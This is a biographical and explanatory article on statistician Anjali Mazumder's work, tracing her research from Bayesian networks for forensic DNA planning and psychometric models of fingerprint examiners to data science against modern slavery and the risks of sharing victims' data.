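# Anjali Mazumder: from forensic statistics to AI, justice and human rights

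## Training and research on DNA evidence, to 2012

Anjali Mazumder is a statistician who works on the use of data and artificial intelligence in justice and human rights, and has held a directorship in this field at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, according to CDAC Network's profile *Dr Anjali Mazumder*. She came to this work from forensic statistics, where researchers usually study how far a piece of evidence should move a court. Her early research dealt with the preceding question of whether the evidence is worth collecting.

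Mazumder holds two master's degrees from the University of Toronto, one in statistics and one in measurement and evaluation (the discipline behind educational and psychological testing), and a doctorate in statistics from Oxford. The World Justice Project, an organisation that promotes the rule of law, lists these degrees in a biography of Mazumder. The biography also lists posts at the Medical Research Council, which funds medical research in the UK; the Forensic Science Service, then the main forensic laboratory provider for police in England and Wales; and the Institute for Work & Health in Canada. It doesn't date the posts, so it is unclear which came before the doctorate.

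Her Oxford thesis, *Planning in Forensic DNA Identification Using Probabilistic Expert Systems*, dates from 2010. Steffen Lauritzen, a Danish statistician who held a chair at Oxford from 2004 to 2014, wrote with her and almost certainly supervised the thesis. His CV at the University of Copenhagen lists it among theses dated 1982 to 2014, after describing his teaching and doctoral supervision. The list appears to be of his own students, since the Mathematics Genealogy Project names him as the adviser of another person on it, Kayvan Sadeghi.

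The subject was close to Lauritzen's work. He co-wrote a 1999 textbook on probabilistic expert systems and co-founded Hugin Expert, a company whose software builds them. A 1995 thesis on the list applied the method to blood typing and parentage in cattle, and two from 2014 deal with DNA mixtures and with fingerprints.

### A paternity case as a network

A probabilistic expert system, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram of uncertain quantities. Arrows link the quantities that directly influence one another, and each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. When an analyst enters observations, an algorithm updates the probabilities of all the other quantities.

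In DNA work, the quantities are mostly genes. Forensic laboratories look at places on the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. Each place is called a genetic marker, and each version of it, labelled by its number of repeats, is called an allele. Everyone carries two alleles at a marker, one from each parent. A laboratory can read both but cannot easily tell which parent each came from.

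In *Graphical Models for Forensic Analysis*, Dawid and Mortera set out a network for a disputed paternity case. The mother, the alleged father and an unnamed alternative man each get two alleles, with probabilities based on how common each allele is in the population. A separate node represents the forensic query, which is whether the alleged father is the true father. If he is, the "true father" in the network takes his alleles, and otherwise takes those of the alternative man. The child inherits one allele from the mother and one from the true father, and each parent's two alleles are equally likely to be passed on.

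To use the network, the analyst sets the query at 50:50, enters the types of the mother, child and alleged father, and has the software calculate the new odds for the query. Because the starting odds were even, the resulting odds equal the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the man is the father divided by their probability if he isn't. The analyst does this for each marker and multiplies the ratios together. The other evidence in the case comes in only after this, as prior odds.

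In the lecture slides *Graphical Models for Forensic Identification Problems*, Lauritzen (2009) worked through a paternity example using one marker. The mother had alleles 15 and 16, the child 15 and 19, and the man two copies of 19. The child's 19 must have come from the father. This man could pass on only a 19, whereas a random man would pass one on with a probability equal to the allele's frequency in the population. The network gave a 92.03% probability that the man was the father and 7.97% that he was not, a likelihood ratio of 11.55. This implies that 19s make up a little under 9% of alleles at that marker. When Lauritzen allowed for mutation on the father's side, the ratio fell to 11.24.

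An analyst can allow for mutation by changing only the small part of the network that handles inheritance. Dawid and Mortera consider this a major advantage of building networks in modules.

### What a marker is worth before anyone types it

A likelihood ratio is used to weigh results already obtained, so a laboratory deciding which markers to type needs another way to judge what each is likely to contribute. Lauritzen and Mazumder (2008) defined a measure for this, Iq, in a two-page paper, *Informativeness of genetic markers for forensic inference*.

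A popular measure of a paternity test's informativeness is its exclusion probability, the chance that the test will rule out a man who is not the father. Lauritzen and Mazumder objected that existing measures ignored mutation and alleles that the laboratory fails to detect, and that they did not apply directly to complex identification problems.

The general idea behind Iq is the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory, measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers to a question. For a yes-or-no query with probability p of "yes", it is

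H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is one half and to 0 when the answer is certain. If Q is the query and X the result that a marker might give, the expected reduction is

I(Q; X) = H(Q) − Σₓ P(x) H(Q | X = x)

The formula takes the current uncertainty and subtracts the average uncertainty that will remain once the result is known, weighting each possible result by its probability. This quantity is usually called mutual information. In his doctoral thesis from Florence, *Pre-Experimental Assessment of Forensic DNA Identification Systems*, Ricciardi attributes the information-theoretic approach to both the 2008 paper and Mazumder's thesis, then gives a similar formula of his own. The formula above is the general form, and Lauritzen and Mazumder's exact definition of Iq may differ in detail.

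As an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds of paternity are even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and a marker excludes 60% of non-fathers but never a true father. Out of 100 such cases, 50 involve a non-father, and the marker excludes 30 of those men, leaving no uncertainty in their cases. Of the 70 men not excluded, 50 are fathers, so the probability of paternity rises to 71% and 0.86 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty across all 100 cases is 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.60 bits, so the marker removes about 0.40 bits on average. A marker that excludes 80% of non-fathers would remove about 0.61 bits.

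Two markers together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, because the second would exclude some of the same men as the first. Two independent markers that each exclude 60% of non-fathers together exclude 84%, and are worth about 0.66 bits rather than 0.79. A laboratory choosing how many markers to pay for therefore has to value them as a set.

Now suppose the 60% marker can mutate, so that in 1% of true father–child pairs (a deliberately high rate) the child seems to have an allele that the father could not have passed on. A mismatch no longer rules the man out, because he still has a 1.6% chance of being the father. The value of the marker drops from 0.40 bits to 0.36. Silent alleles, which the laboratory's test does not pick up, have a similar effect. A father with a 12 and a silent allele looks like a man with two 12s. If he passes on the silent one and the mother passes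 on a 14, the child looks like someone with two 14s, and the true father appears to be ruled out.

Lauritzen and Mazumder found that allowing for mutation and for silent and null alleles reduced Iq and could change the order in which markers ranked. In the invented setting, a marker that excludes 62% of non-fathers ranks just above the 60% marker, at 0.41 bits to 0.40, as long as neither mutates. If only the 62% marker mutates, at a rate of 1%, it falls to 0.38 bits and ranks below the other.

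Iq ranked most markers slightly differently from comparable measures. For an ordinary paternity test, a laboratory that used one of the older measures would probably have chosen its markers nearly as well. The stronger argument for Iq is that it applies to any forensic query an analyst can represent as a network, including awkward ones.

### Whom to test, and with what

The awkward ones were the business of Mazumder's thesis. As Mazumder and Lauritzen, in *Information-Theoretic Value of Evidence Analysis Using Probabilistic Expert Systems*, a workshop abstract from 2012, describe it, she applied Iq to planning problems in forensic genetics: how many people and how many markers to type, and which ones, to get enough information for an evaluation. (The abstract places her at a company called EDMI Services Ltd., which her later biography leaves out, with a move to the University of Warwick from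 1 September 2012.)

Lauritzen's slides show that the choice of people to test can matter a great deal. If the alleged father is unavailable and his brother gives a sample instead, the likelihood ratio falls from 11.55 to 6.27, even with the same two 19s. The slides also cover an unidentified body that may be the father of two children. With the same data as before, plus a second child who has alleles 16 and 19, the ratio rises from 11.55 to 21.27. Two independent matches with ratios of 11.55 would have given about 133. The second child adds much less than that because both children inherited from one man, and the first child had already shown that he carried a 19.

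Each of those ratios applies to a particular result, but a planner has to average over all the results that might come back, as an expected reduction in entropy does. Ricciardi's thesis grew out of work with the International Organization for Migration, which was helping migrants to bring in relatives from abroad. He points out that it may be worth knowing how decisive a test is likely to be before spending money and time on getting a sample from another country or exhuming a body.

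By 2012 Mazumder and Lauritzen were presenting Iq as a general criterion for the value of evidence. They defined this value as how much a piece of evidence should reduce uncertainty about a query, judged before anyone collects it. Because information is seldom free, they noted, an expert needs a way to decide beforehand whether to acquire it and which sources to consult. They proposed a decision-theoretic framework for choosing between tests and wanted to extend it to cases with several types of evidence.

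One example of such a case is a fictional robbery that Dawid and Mortera use. A security guard reports four intruders, one of whom punched him in the face. Police find red acrylic fibres on a cut metal grille, and the suspect's jumper is red acrylic. Blood on the jumper matches the guard's type but not the suspect's. In the network, once an analyst fixes the number of offenders and whether the suspect was one of them, the fibre evidence has no further bearing on the blood or the guard's account, so the analyst can calculate the fibre part separately. The blood and the guard's account stay connected because both depend on the punch. Mazumder and Lauritzen planned to use this kind of structure, but their abstract describes their method and aims without giving a worked case or numerical results for mixed evidence.

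Computation was one obstacle. A marker with 20 alleles allows 210 genotypes, so ten such markers allow more than 10²³ profiles for a single person, before the analyst considers relatives or compares sets of markers. Where exact calculation and exhaustive search were infeasible, Mazumder and Lauritzen used Monte Carlo sampling, which gives an approximate answer by drawing possible results at random from the model and averaging over them.

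Iq can also be no better than the network used to calculate it. Standard networks assume that allele frequencies are known, although they are estimated from a database, and that the population is uniform, although it is typically a mixture of subgroups. Dawid and Mortera show how to relax both assumptions, but this makes the alleles of supposedly unrelated people depend on one another, which makes exact calculation even harder.

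Ricciardi raised different objections. His first was that such a measure is not specific to the case, because it treats every family member's DNA as unobserved, though he also offered a version that accounts for the relatives already typed. His second, that the measure depends on prior probabilities, is harder to resolve. If the illustration above starts from a 90% probability of paternity instead of 50%, the 60% marker provides only 0.23 bits, and the two sides in a trial may never agree on where to start. He also doubted that an average number of bits would mean much to a judge, who is more concerned with the risk that the test will support the wrong side. This seems right, since a man who is not the father has little use for the figure of 0.40 bits and will want to know that the marker fails to exclude 40% of men in his position.

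He proposed instead to work out in advance, for the particular family, how the likelihood ratio would be distributed if the man were the relative and if he were not, and to read the risk of misleading evidence from those distributions. Corradi and Ricciardi (2013) published the approach, with several real cases, in *Evaluation of Kinship Identification Systems Based on STR DNA Profiles*. The 2008 paper has only three citations on the Scopus count in its Copenhagen record, but work on the problem continued. *Choosing supplementary markers in forensic casework* (2014) offered another method for deciding which extra markers to type when the standard set leaves a family case ambiguous.

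## Carnegie Mellon and the study of fingerprint examiners, 2012 to 2021

Mazumder moved to Warwick in 2012 and joined the advisory committee of Canada's National DNA Data Bank the same year, according to the World Justice Project. The annual report of the National DNA Data Bank (2013) describes her as a research fellow in Warwick's statistics department. The National DNA Data Bank (2015) repeated this wording exactly, so the description may have been out of date by then.

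The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) runs the data bank, which compares the DNA profiles of convicted offenders with profiles from crime scenes. By the end of March 2013 it held 266,355 offender profiles and 83,804 crime scene profiles, and had found 26,013 matches between the two. Under the Government of Canada's *DNA Data Bank Advisory Committee Regulations* (2000), the committee advises the head of the RCMP on how to run the data bank, on request or on its own initiative. In 2013 its seven members came from science, law, privacy, policing and ethics, and met two or three times a year. The chairperson, Garry Loeppky, said this mix of backgrounds helped to balance public safety against individual rights. Mazumder's post on the committee is her earliest known one to deal with people's rights as well as statistics.

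It was also related to her research. In December 2014 Canada amended its law to let the data bank support searches for missing people, in which investigators may have to decide which relatives to test. The annual reports don't record what individual members advised.

It is unclear when Mazumder left the committee. A minister appoints members for up to five years at a time and may reappoint them, so a single full term would have ended in 2017. The 2014/15 report still lists her as a member, but the RCMP's undated list of current members, *National DNA Data Bank Advisory Committee members*, does not.

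### The post at Carnegie Mellon

Mazumder's biography also lists a post at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, as an assistant research professor of statistics and data science and an affiliate of the university's Block Center for Technology and Society. The biography gives no dates for the post, and it is unclear when it began or ended. The firmest evidence of when she worked there is the CV of Amanda Luby, who completed a doctorate in statistics at the university in 2019 and lists Mazumder and Brian Junker, a Carnegie Mellon statistics professor, as her supervisors. By October 2019 Mazumder was giving the Alan Turing Institute as her address on a paper, though her biography lists the two posts side by side.

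Luby's doctorate connects Mazumder to the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE). Carnegie Mellon University's *CSAFE Lab Group* describes it as a centre with six core universities, including Carnegie Mellon, that studies the statistical basis for interpreting fingerprints, bullet marks and digital evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded it. CSAFE paid Luby's tuition and stipend from 2016 to 2019, and the same federal award supported the paper that Luby, Mazumder and Junker wrote together. Mazumder therefore at least worked on research the centre funded. It is unclear whether she also held a title there, because a CSAFE news item about the paper gives only her Turing role.

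Some of Luby's early doctoral work was on Mazumder's own subject. In 2017 she wrote a report for CSAFE on methods for combining forensic evidence and presented a graphical model for doing so. That year she and Joseph Kadane, another member of her thesis committee, also presented a statistical approach to testing fingerprint examiners, which they published in 2018. It used item response theory, a family of models that separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the tasks they were given. Luby and Kadane had therefore applied these models to fingerprint examiners before the paper Mazumder co-wrote, which is largely a survey of results from Luby's thesis. But Mazumder had a background in the field, since one of her master's degrees was in measurement and evaluation.

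### Why an average error rate misleads

A fingerprint comparison starts with a latent print, an often smudged or incomplete mark left by a finger at a crime scene. The examiner first decides whether the print has enough detail to be of value. If it does, the examiner compares it with a reference print from a known person and reaches one of three conclusions: individualization (the prints have the same source), exclusion (they have different sources) or inconclusive. Examiners choose for themselves which small ridge features to compare, and they differ in how much similarity they require before declaring a match.

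In *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (preprint 2019; *Behaviormetrika*, June 2020), Luby, Mazumder and Junker studied these differences using data from the FBI's 2011 "black box" study of examiners' accuracy. The FBI study gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs, and the researchers knew which pairs truly matched. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the relevant decisions and wrongly excluded one in 7.5%. Five examiners made all the false matches, while 85% of examiners made at least one false exclusion. Laboratories have extra safeguards in casework, so these are not error rates for finished cases.

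The two percentages exclude inconclusive responses, which made up 4,907 of the 17,121 total, or 29%. They also average over examiners who judged different pairs of prints, so an examiner with a poor score may just have been given harder ones. In the routine proficiency tests that laboratories use, everyone answers the same 10 to 12 questions, but most of the questions are so easy that the great majority of participants score 100%, and the results generally can't distinguish experts from non-experts.

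Luby and her co-authors began with the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An examiner's chance of being right depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. An examiner with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of being right on a task of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The model can also reverse a ranking based on raw scores, because a weaker examiner can score higher on easier tasks. An examiner with an ability of 0 will be right 73% of the time on tasks of difficulty −1, while one with an ability of 1 will be right only half the time on tasks of difficulty 1.

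The model estimates the examiners' abilities and the pairs' difficulties together, from the same answers. This is possible because the examiners' sets overlapped, with an average of 23 examiners judging each pair. The model assigns a high difficulty to a pair that many able examiners get wrong, and a high ability to an examiner who gets such pairs right.

Luby and colleagues found that estimated ability varied substantially even among examiners who scored between 94% and 96% correct, partly because some had seen harder pairs. These examiners also differed in how often they reached a firm conclusion, from about 40% to 60% of their pairs. Overall, the results largely agreed with those of an ordinary error-rate analysis, but they allowed a fairer comparison of individuals.

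The model counts a false match and a false exclusion as the same kind of mistake. This weakness matters in court, where a defendant would want to know if an examiner had made a false match. One examiner who had made a false match still received a relatively high ability estimate because they rarely made false exclusions.

For this first model, the researchers followed the FBI study and treated inconclusives as missing at random. That assumption is hard to believe, since examiners presumably give more inconclusives on hard pairs. It also means that an examiner who avoids every hard pair can keep a near-perfect score. Oddly, counting inconclusives as errors generally raises the ability estimates, because many of the tasks then look harder.

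Examiners had also rated the difficulty of each pair on a five-point scale from "obvious" to "very difficult". Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, but this did not appear to be related to their ability. Examiners tended to overrate the difficulty of middling pairs and underrate that of very easy and very hard ones. An examiner's sense of difficulty is therefore an unreliable guide to the risk of error, especially for the hardest prints.

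### Modelling each decision

To make use of the inconclusives, the researchers turned to item response trees, which break a response into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Their main tree has five:

1. Is the latent print of value?
2. Does the pair contain enough information to go further?
3. Does it look more like a match or a non-match?
4. If a match, is the examiner certain enough to declare an individualization, or is it an inconclusive that was merely "close"?
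5. If a non-match, is the examiner certain enough to declare an exclusion, or is it an inconclusive because the two prints show no overlapping area?

Each decision has its own Rasch formula. The examiner's number now represents a tendency towards one choice, such as a readiness to call prints worthless, and the other number represents how strongly the pair of prints inclines examiners towards one choice. The probability of a final response is the product of the probabilities of the decisions leading to it. As an invented example, suppose an examiner has a 90% chance of finding the latent print of value, a 90% chance of finding enough information, a 95% chance of leaning towards a non-match and an 80% chance of being certain. The chance of an exclusion is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 62%.

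In one real case, Examiner 55 called a pair of prints from different sources a "close" inconclusive, meaning that it resembled a match. Based on that examiner's other answers and other examiners' answers on the same pair, the model estimated a 78% chance of an exclusion and a 20% chance of a "close". The researchers suggest flagging responses like this as possible indecision. An ordinary error rate would not count them, because an inconclusive is neither right nor wrong.

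Examiners varied most in how readily they judged a latent print to have "no value" and how willing they were to commit to a firm conclusion. Most gave 20 to 40 inconclusives and 15 to 35 "no value" responses, but some gave as few as 5 or as many as 60. Differences remained after the model accounted for the prints each examiner saw. They could affect real cases, since an examiner who dismisses a usable print may let a guilty person go free, and one who persists with a poor print may make a false match. But the prints generally influenced decisions more than the examiners did. On the first decision, examiners' tendencies ranged from about −6 to 6, and the values for the prints from about −10 to 20.

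The categories are less reliable than the tree suggests. In the original study, 32 of the 169 examiners said that a latent print was good enough only for an exclusion and then declared an individualization with it. Seven months later, the FBI gave 72 of the examiners 25 of the same pairs again. They repeated 89% of their individualizations and 90% of their exclusions, but only 68% of their inconclusives. They repeated their reasons for an inconclusive even less often, 44% of the time for "close" and 21% for "insufficient". The lower branches of the five-decision tree depend on these reasons, so they are its weakest part. For the next stage of their analysis, Luby and her co-authors used a simpler tree without these reasons.

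### Tests without an answer key

The FBI knew which pairs of prints came from the same source, but that does not show whether an examiner should have been able to tell. For a badly smudged print, "no value" may be the best answer. The researchers wanted to estimate the expected response to each pair, which could be no value, inconclusive or conclusive.

One way to do this is cultural consensus theory, a method for studying groups whose members share knowledge the researcher lacks. It estimates the group's answer to each question and each member's competence at the same time, giving more weight to more competent members. In the version used here, every pair has a position on a scale from "no value" through "inconclusive" to "conclusive". Each examiner perceives that position with some error and applies their own cut-off points, which may be stricter or looser than the group's.

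The researchers compared answer keys from this model, two variants of it, an item response tree and a simple count of the most common response. The models' answers differed on only 48 of the 744 pairs. On five of those, one key had "no value" and another had a conclusive answer. The original consensus model tended to follow the majority even when a sizeable minority had reached a conclusion. For example, it gave "no value" for one pair that eight examiners had correctly excluded. The two variants gave "inconclusive" for these five pairs, although most examiners had answered either "no value" or "exclusion". The researchers preferred the tree because it fitted the data better and did not require the responses to lie on a single scale.

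They propose using such keys to give examiners feedback when they call a print worthless or inconclusive but most of their colleagues could have reached a conclusion. This would probably make examiners more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If most examiners are too cautious about some kind of print, the key will reflect that. Feedback based on the original consensus model would have marked the eight examiners who made the correct exclusion as wrong.

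Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2021), in *Psychometrics for Forensic Fingerprint Comparisons*, describe how analyzing fingerprint comparisons differs from educational testing, where item response theory is well established. Comparison tasks have no answer keys, the structure of the response process needs its own model, and privacy rules withhold information about the examiners and the prints. The FBI could not release the fingerprint images or details of the examiners' training and experience. Researchers can therefore use the models to identify an unusually hesitant examiner or an unusually hard pair of prints, but not to explain the hesitancy or difficulty.

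Luby continued the work after moving to Swarthmore College, with a CSAFE grant of $189,386 to bring item response theory into forensic proficiency testing. She published a study of individual fingerprint examiners' decision thresholds in 2023, and won a young investigator award that year for applying the approach to firearms examiners. Luby's CV lists no publications with Mazumder after the 2021 chapter.

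CSAFE promoted the 2020 paper to practitioners. Its two-page summary, *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, dated January 2025, presents the fairer comparison of examiners as a substantial improvement on error-rate studies, but doesn't name a laboratory that has adopted the method. It may be a reissue, as CSAFE was already advertising a summary with the same title in 2021. The centre's funding ended on 31 May 2024, according to Amstat News' *Federal Budget Cuts Leave Forensic Science Projects Unfinished, Student Researchers Defunded* (2024). Luby's CV lists her grant as running until 2025.

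## The Alan Turing Institute and data on modern slavery, from 2019

Mazumder was working at the Alan Turing Institute in London by February 2019, when she spoke for it at a conference in New York, but her exact starting date is unclear. The institute does much of its research with universities, public bodies, charities and companies. Her title was thematic lead on AI, justice and human rights, and CDAC Network credits her with establishing the theme.

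Judging by the projects, a theme lead set a research agenda and found partners and money for it across the institute. The World Justice Project lists three strands under Mazumder's theme: AI against modern slavery and similar crimes, statistics and the law, and ways to measure bias in algorithms used in justice. In an undated interview with DataIQ, a publisher for the data industry, she said she worked across the institute's programmes on AI (with a focus on safe and ethical systems), defence and security, and public policy. The institute's undated job notice, *Research Assistant, Data Sharing for Human Rights Applications*, names the defence and security programme among the funders of the slavery research, along with programmes on finance and on AI for science and government. This range of backers had a drawback, because people who support victims and people who pursue criminals can want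 the same data for different purposes.

Modern slavery is an umbrella term for forced labour, human trafficking and similar exploitation. Mazumder told DataIQ that her team was modelling the pathways that lead people into it, to find where someone could intervene. *CCC / Code 8.7 Applying AI in the Fight Against Modern Slavery* (Bliss, Briers and colleagues, 2021), a report whose steering committee included Mazumder, gives an imagined example. A drought and then a flood ruin a poor farming community. Nobody there can borrow cheaply, so people leave for the city and end up in exploitative jobs. An affordable loan might prevent this, whereas a police raid can help only after the exploitation has begun.

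### Counting a hidden population

Mazumder told DataIQ that about 40 million people were in slavery, and that 9,000 a day would have to get out of it to meet a United Nations target by 2025. She thought the target might be too optimistic. The two figures are inconsistent, because at that rate it would take just over 12 years for 40 million people to get out.

They do fit a deadline of 2030, which is probably where the 9,000 came from. According to *Code 8.7*, a conference notice from the Computing Research Association, countries agreed under Target 8.7 to take measures to end forced labour, modern slavery and human trafficking by 2030. The 2025 deadline was for child labour, which was still widespread when that date passed.

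The estimate of 40 million is also out of date. The most recent official estimate appears to be for 2021. *The tensions of data sharing for human rights* (Hancock, Mahesh and colleagues, 2024) gives it as up to 50 million. *Leveraging Data Science and AI to Eradicate Modern Slavery*, an abstract for the SciDataCon conference in October 2025, still used a figure of over 50 million. Freeing that many people between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 would mean freeing about 34,000 a day, even if nobody else were enslaved in the meantime.

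All these totals are uncertain. Mazumder said that the 40 million figure came from disparate sources with large gaps, and that combining sources can miss some people and count others twice. Capture–recapture is a standard statistical method for dealing with both problems.

Suppose the police have a list of 200 victims and a charity has a list of 150, with 30 names on both, so the lists cover 320 people. A statistician can use the overlap to estimate how many victims are on neither list. The police found 30 of the charity's 150, or one in five. If they also found one in five of all victims, there are 1,000 in all (200 × 150 ÷ 30), and 680 are on neither list.

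The method assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If the charity and the police draw on the same cases, they might share 60 names, and the estimate would fall to 500 even though the number of victims was the same. If the charity's clients avoid the police, the overlap might be only 10, and the estimate would rise to 3,000. Clerical errors can also distort the estimate, which doubles to 2,000 if misspellings hide 15 of the original 30 matches.

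With three or more lists, researchers can model some of the dependence between them, an approach called multiple systems estimation. *Machine learning methods for “wicked” problems* (Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which Mazumder co-wrote, mentions the approach only as other people's work and says that accurate national estimates remain a research problem. There is no sign that Mazumder used the method herself, but it shows why she cared about data sharing, since finding the overlap between two lists requires some way of comparing the people on them.

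### Code 8.7 and indirect evidence

The New York conference was called Code 8.7, after the UN target. Its main organiser was Delta 8.7, a United Nations University project with funding from the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. The partners were the Turing, the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, Arizona State University's Global Security Initiative, the Computing Community Consortium and a business initiative called Tech Against Trafficking. Landman, Trodd and colleagues (2019) report in *Code 8.7* that the conference had more than 30 speakers and 120 participants.

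Mazumder represented the Turing on the organising committee. In her talk she said that AI was not a silver bullet, and then listed five things it could help with:

- measuring how common slavery is and mapping who is vulnerable to it
- understanding the pathways into exploitation, so as to prevent it
- finding perpetrators and victims
- building tools for prosecutors that are reliable and admissible in court
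- directing resources to victims and the groups that support them

Most of this was still an ambition. The organising committee saw plenty of basic research and small-scale experiments, but little work to turn them into widely used tools. The field also lacked a standard way to record forced labour or trafficking as data.

The Rights Lab was already using satellite images to search for brick kilns in South Asia. Mazumder did not help run the project, but cited it to DataIQ as a way to find hidden victims. Kilns are visible from space, and in rural India they can indicate a risk of bonded labour, in which people work to pay off a debt. A satellite image can't show whether the workers are free to leave, so Landman, then the Rights Lab's executive director, described the result as an estimate of the number of sites where slavery was likely, rather than a count of cases. The images can help inspectors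 decide where to go, but they can't help find domestic servants held in private homes.

Mazumder's own team looked for indirect evidence in payments. Traffickers may launder much of their income through ordinary banks, and at a webinar in February 2021 she described using network analysis and anomaly detection to find patterns in the flows. According to *How AI is helping uncover modern slavery*, an article by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, she wanted to combine these methods with multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records. Banks could use it to work out how many of their customers send money to the same group of accounts. ITU reports no results from the work. An unusual pattern is only a reason to investigate further, since the payments of a migrant who sends most of their wages home may also look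 unusual.

According to United Nations University's *History of Code 8.7* (2023), Code 8.7 continued after the conference with a committee meeting at the Turing in June 2019 and a workshop in March 2020. The workshop brought together more than 50 computing researchers with anti-slavery practitioners and survivors. Its main result was the 2021 report by Bliss and colleagues, which set out a long-term research agenda built around five imagined scenarios.

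In one scenario, a trafficking survivor called Susan receives an eviction notice and asks an AI assistant to find her somewhere to live. The assistant has a record of her past, treats the eviction as a possible route back into exploitation, and directs her to safer housing and legal aid. Chatbots can now do parts of this, such as explaining tenancy law in plain language. But during her crisis the imagined assistant also collects information useful to researchers, social services and the police. A survivor with reason to fear the police might not want to confide in it.

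### What predicts slavery in a country

The 2021 paper by Lavelle-Hill and colleagues is the most detailed statistical work on slavery that Mazumder is known to have co-written. The researchers studied which features of a country are associated with a high rate of slavery. They had 70 data points, which were survey-based estimates for 48 countries, 22 of them with estimates for both 2016 and 2018. They also had 106 possible predictors, including measures of poverty, education and armed conflict. With more predictors than data points, an ordinary regression can fit the data perfectly and still be useless for predicting the rate in a new country.

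To get around this, they compressed the predictors into six broad themes. They then fitted a decision tree, which uses a series of thresholds to sort countries into groups and predicts a rate for each group. They tested the model by leaving out each data point in turn and predicting it from the rest.

The best model's estimates were off by an average of 0.227 percentage points, about a third less than the 0.349 from guessing the median for every country. But the median rate of slavery was only 0.46%, so the average error was about half a typical rate. The model also tended to give estimates that were too low for the countries with the most slavery. The researchers compared many models on the same test and kept no separate data for a final check, so these figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

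Several other models did almost as well, and the researchers checked whether the same themes mattered in them. They call such a group of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In the best model, access to resources was the most important theme, while democratic rule and armed conflict mattered little. In three of the others, democratic rule and armed conflict mattered most. A government that relied on the best model alone could easily have funded the wrong policy.

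Earlier quantitative work had largely neglected the physical security of women. Where people had poor access to things like clean water, electricity and education, the model predicted more slavery if women were also unsafe. This pattern across countries doesn't establish that protecting women would reduce slavery, or show how any one person came to be enslaved.

Lavelle-Hill and her co-authors argued that their broad search was better at finding new predictors than starting from existing theory. The accuracy scores only weakly support this, because a decision tree that used about 35 predictors chosen from the literature was wrong by 0.228 points, practically the same as the best model. The researchers also produced estimates for more than 170 countries without survey data. Their sample included no countries in Western Europe or North America, so the estimates for those regions deserve particular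 caution.

### Sharing data about victims

Mazumder saw scattered records as the main difficulty in Britain. In *The Modern Slavery Act* (2020), the law firm Bates Wells' interview with her and Andrew Wallis, the head of the anti-slavery charity Unseen, she said that organisations collected data in different ways and often could not use one another's, and that nobody knew who held which data. She wanted them to share data across sectors, within legal and ethical limits, and linked the small number of prosecutions to a lack of evidence gathering.

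She and Mark Briers, a colleague at the Turing, led a project on the problem. The Modern Slavery PEC, a research centre that helped to fund the project, lists the partners on its page *Enabling trust, security and privacy in addressing modern slavery* as Oxford's Bonavero Institute, the Open Data Institute and a data group led by Wallis. The project was to focus on domestic servitude and online sexual exploitation, and its overall goal was to get data shared.

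Hancock and colleagues are much warier about sharing in the project's main paper. In 2021 and 2022 they interviewed 37 people from charities, law enforcement, government, business and research. They also held three workshops, with a total of 16 participants, and mapped who passed data to whom. Many of the people they spoke to felt a moral duty to share. One pointed out that a detailed record can spare victims from having to retell their story repeatedly.

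The map showed the Home Office near the centre of the network. It runs the National Referral Mechanism, the UK's system for identifying potential victims and getting them support, but it also enforces immigration law. In 2018 two organisations complained that the police were passing data about victims and witnesses to the Home Office for immigration enforcement. The police inspectorate found evidence that this could help abusers, who used the threat of police involvement to control their victims. The inspectorate called for a firewall between the two systems, but the Home Office declined to build one. Victims who expect to be deported have good reason not to report a crime, so sharing their data can put people in danger and leave the authorities with less data.

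Hancock and colleagues also heard of sensitive case data in improvised spreadsheets, and of anonymised datasets that someone with local knowledge could combine to identify a person. Data could also be misleading. One workshop participant thought Romanian victims might be over-represented because the authorities had made a special effort to find them. Organisations also withheld data that they could probably have shared legally, because they were confused about the law.

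The researchers recruited people through existing contacts and recommendations and did not interview any victims. Their study is therefore good evidence of what professionals worried about, but not of how often the harms occurred. The evidence on immigration enforcement is stronger because it comes from an official inspection.

Mazumder and her colleagues reached a similar view of work at sea, where, she had told DataIQ, victims were especially hard to count. For *Trouble at Sea*, Hancock, Hui and colleagues (2024) consulted ten experts on maritime human rights investigations. The researchers found that having more datasets did not necessarily prevent harm, and that many technical products seemed not to meet the needs of the people affected. Ship-tracking data, for instance, can help rescuers protect migrants in small boats, but it can also help border forces target them. The researchers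 recommended closer work with affected communities over more large-scale monitoring. Ten experts are too few to show how well such tools work in general, but ship-tracking data can be used in both ways regardless of the sample size.

One of the proposed technical safeguards is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Ravn (2025), in *Towards synthetic data justice for development*, examines a series of such datasets from the International Organization for Migration and Microsoft, the latest of which draws on data about more than 222,000 trafficking survivors. Ravn is concerned that these datasets raise questions of justice as well as privacy. They also can't solve double counting, because an artificial record doesn't correspond to a real person who could be matched with another list. Multi-party computation could in principle help with this by letting a charity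 and the police learn that they had, say, 30 names in common without revealing any of them.

The World Economic Forum's *Harnessing Data and Intelligence for Collective Advantage* (2026) describes another approach, in which a partnership against forced labour links existing databases without moving or centralising the data. This avoids creating one large store that could be stolen, but it would not protect a victim from an immigration officer with permission to search the linked records.

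That takes rules about who may use the data and for what. Landman and colleagues wanted organisations to collect data only for a clear purpose and to avoid identifying details where possible. Bliss and colleagues imagined a system in which survivors could see how agencies used their data and withdraw consent at any time, with audits to check that the agencies complied. They also recommended hiring survivors as members of research projects.

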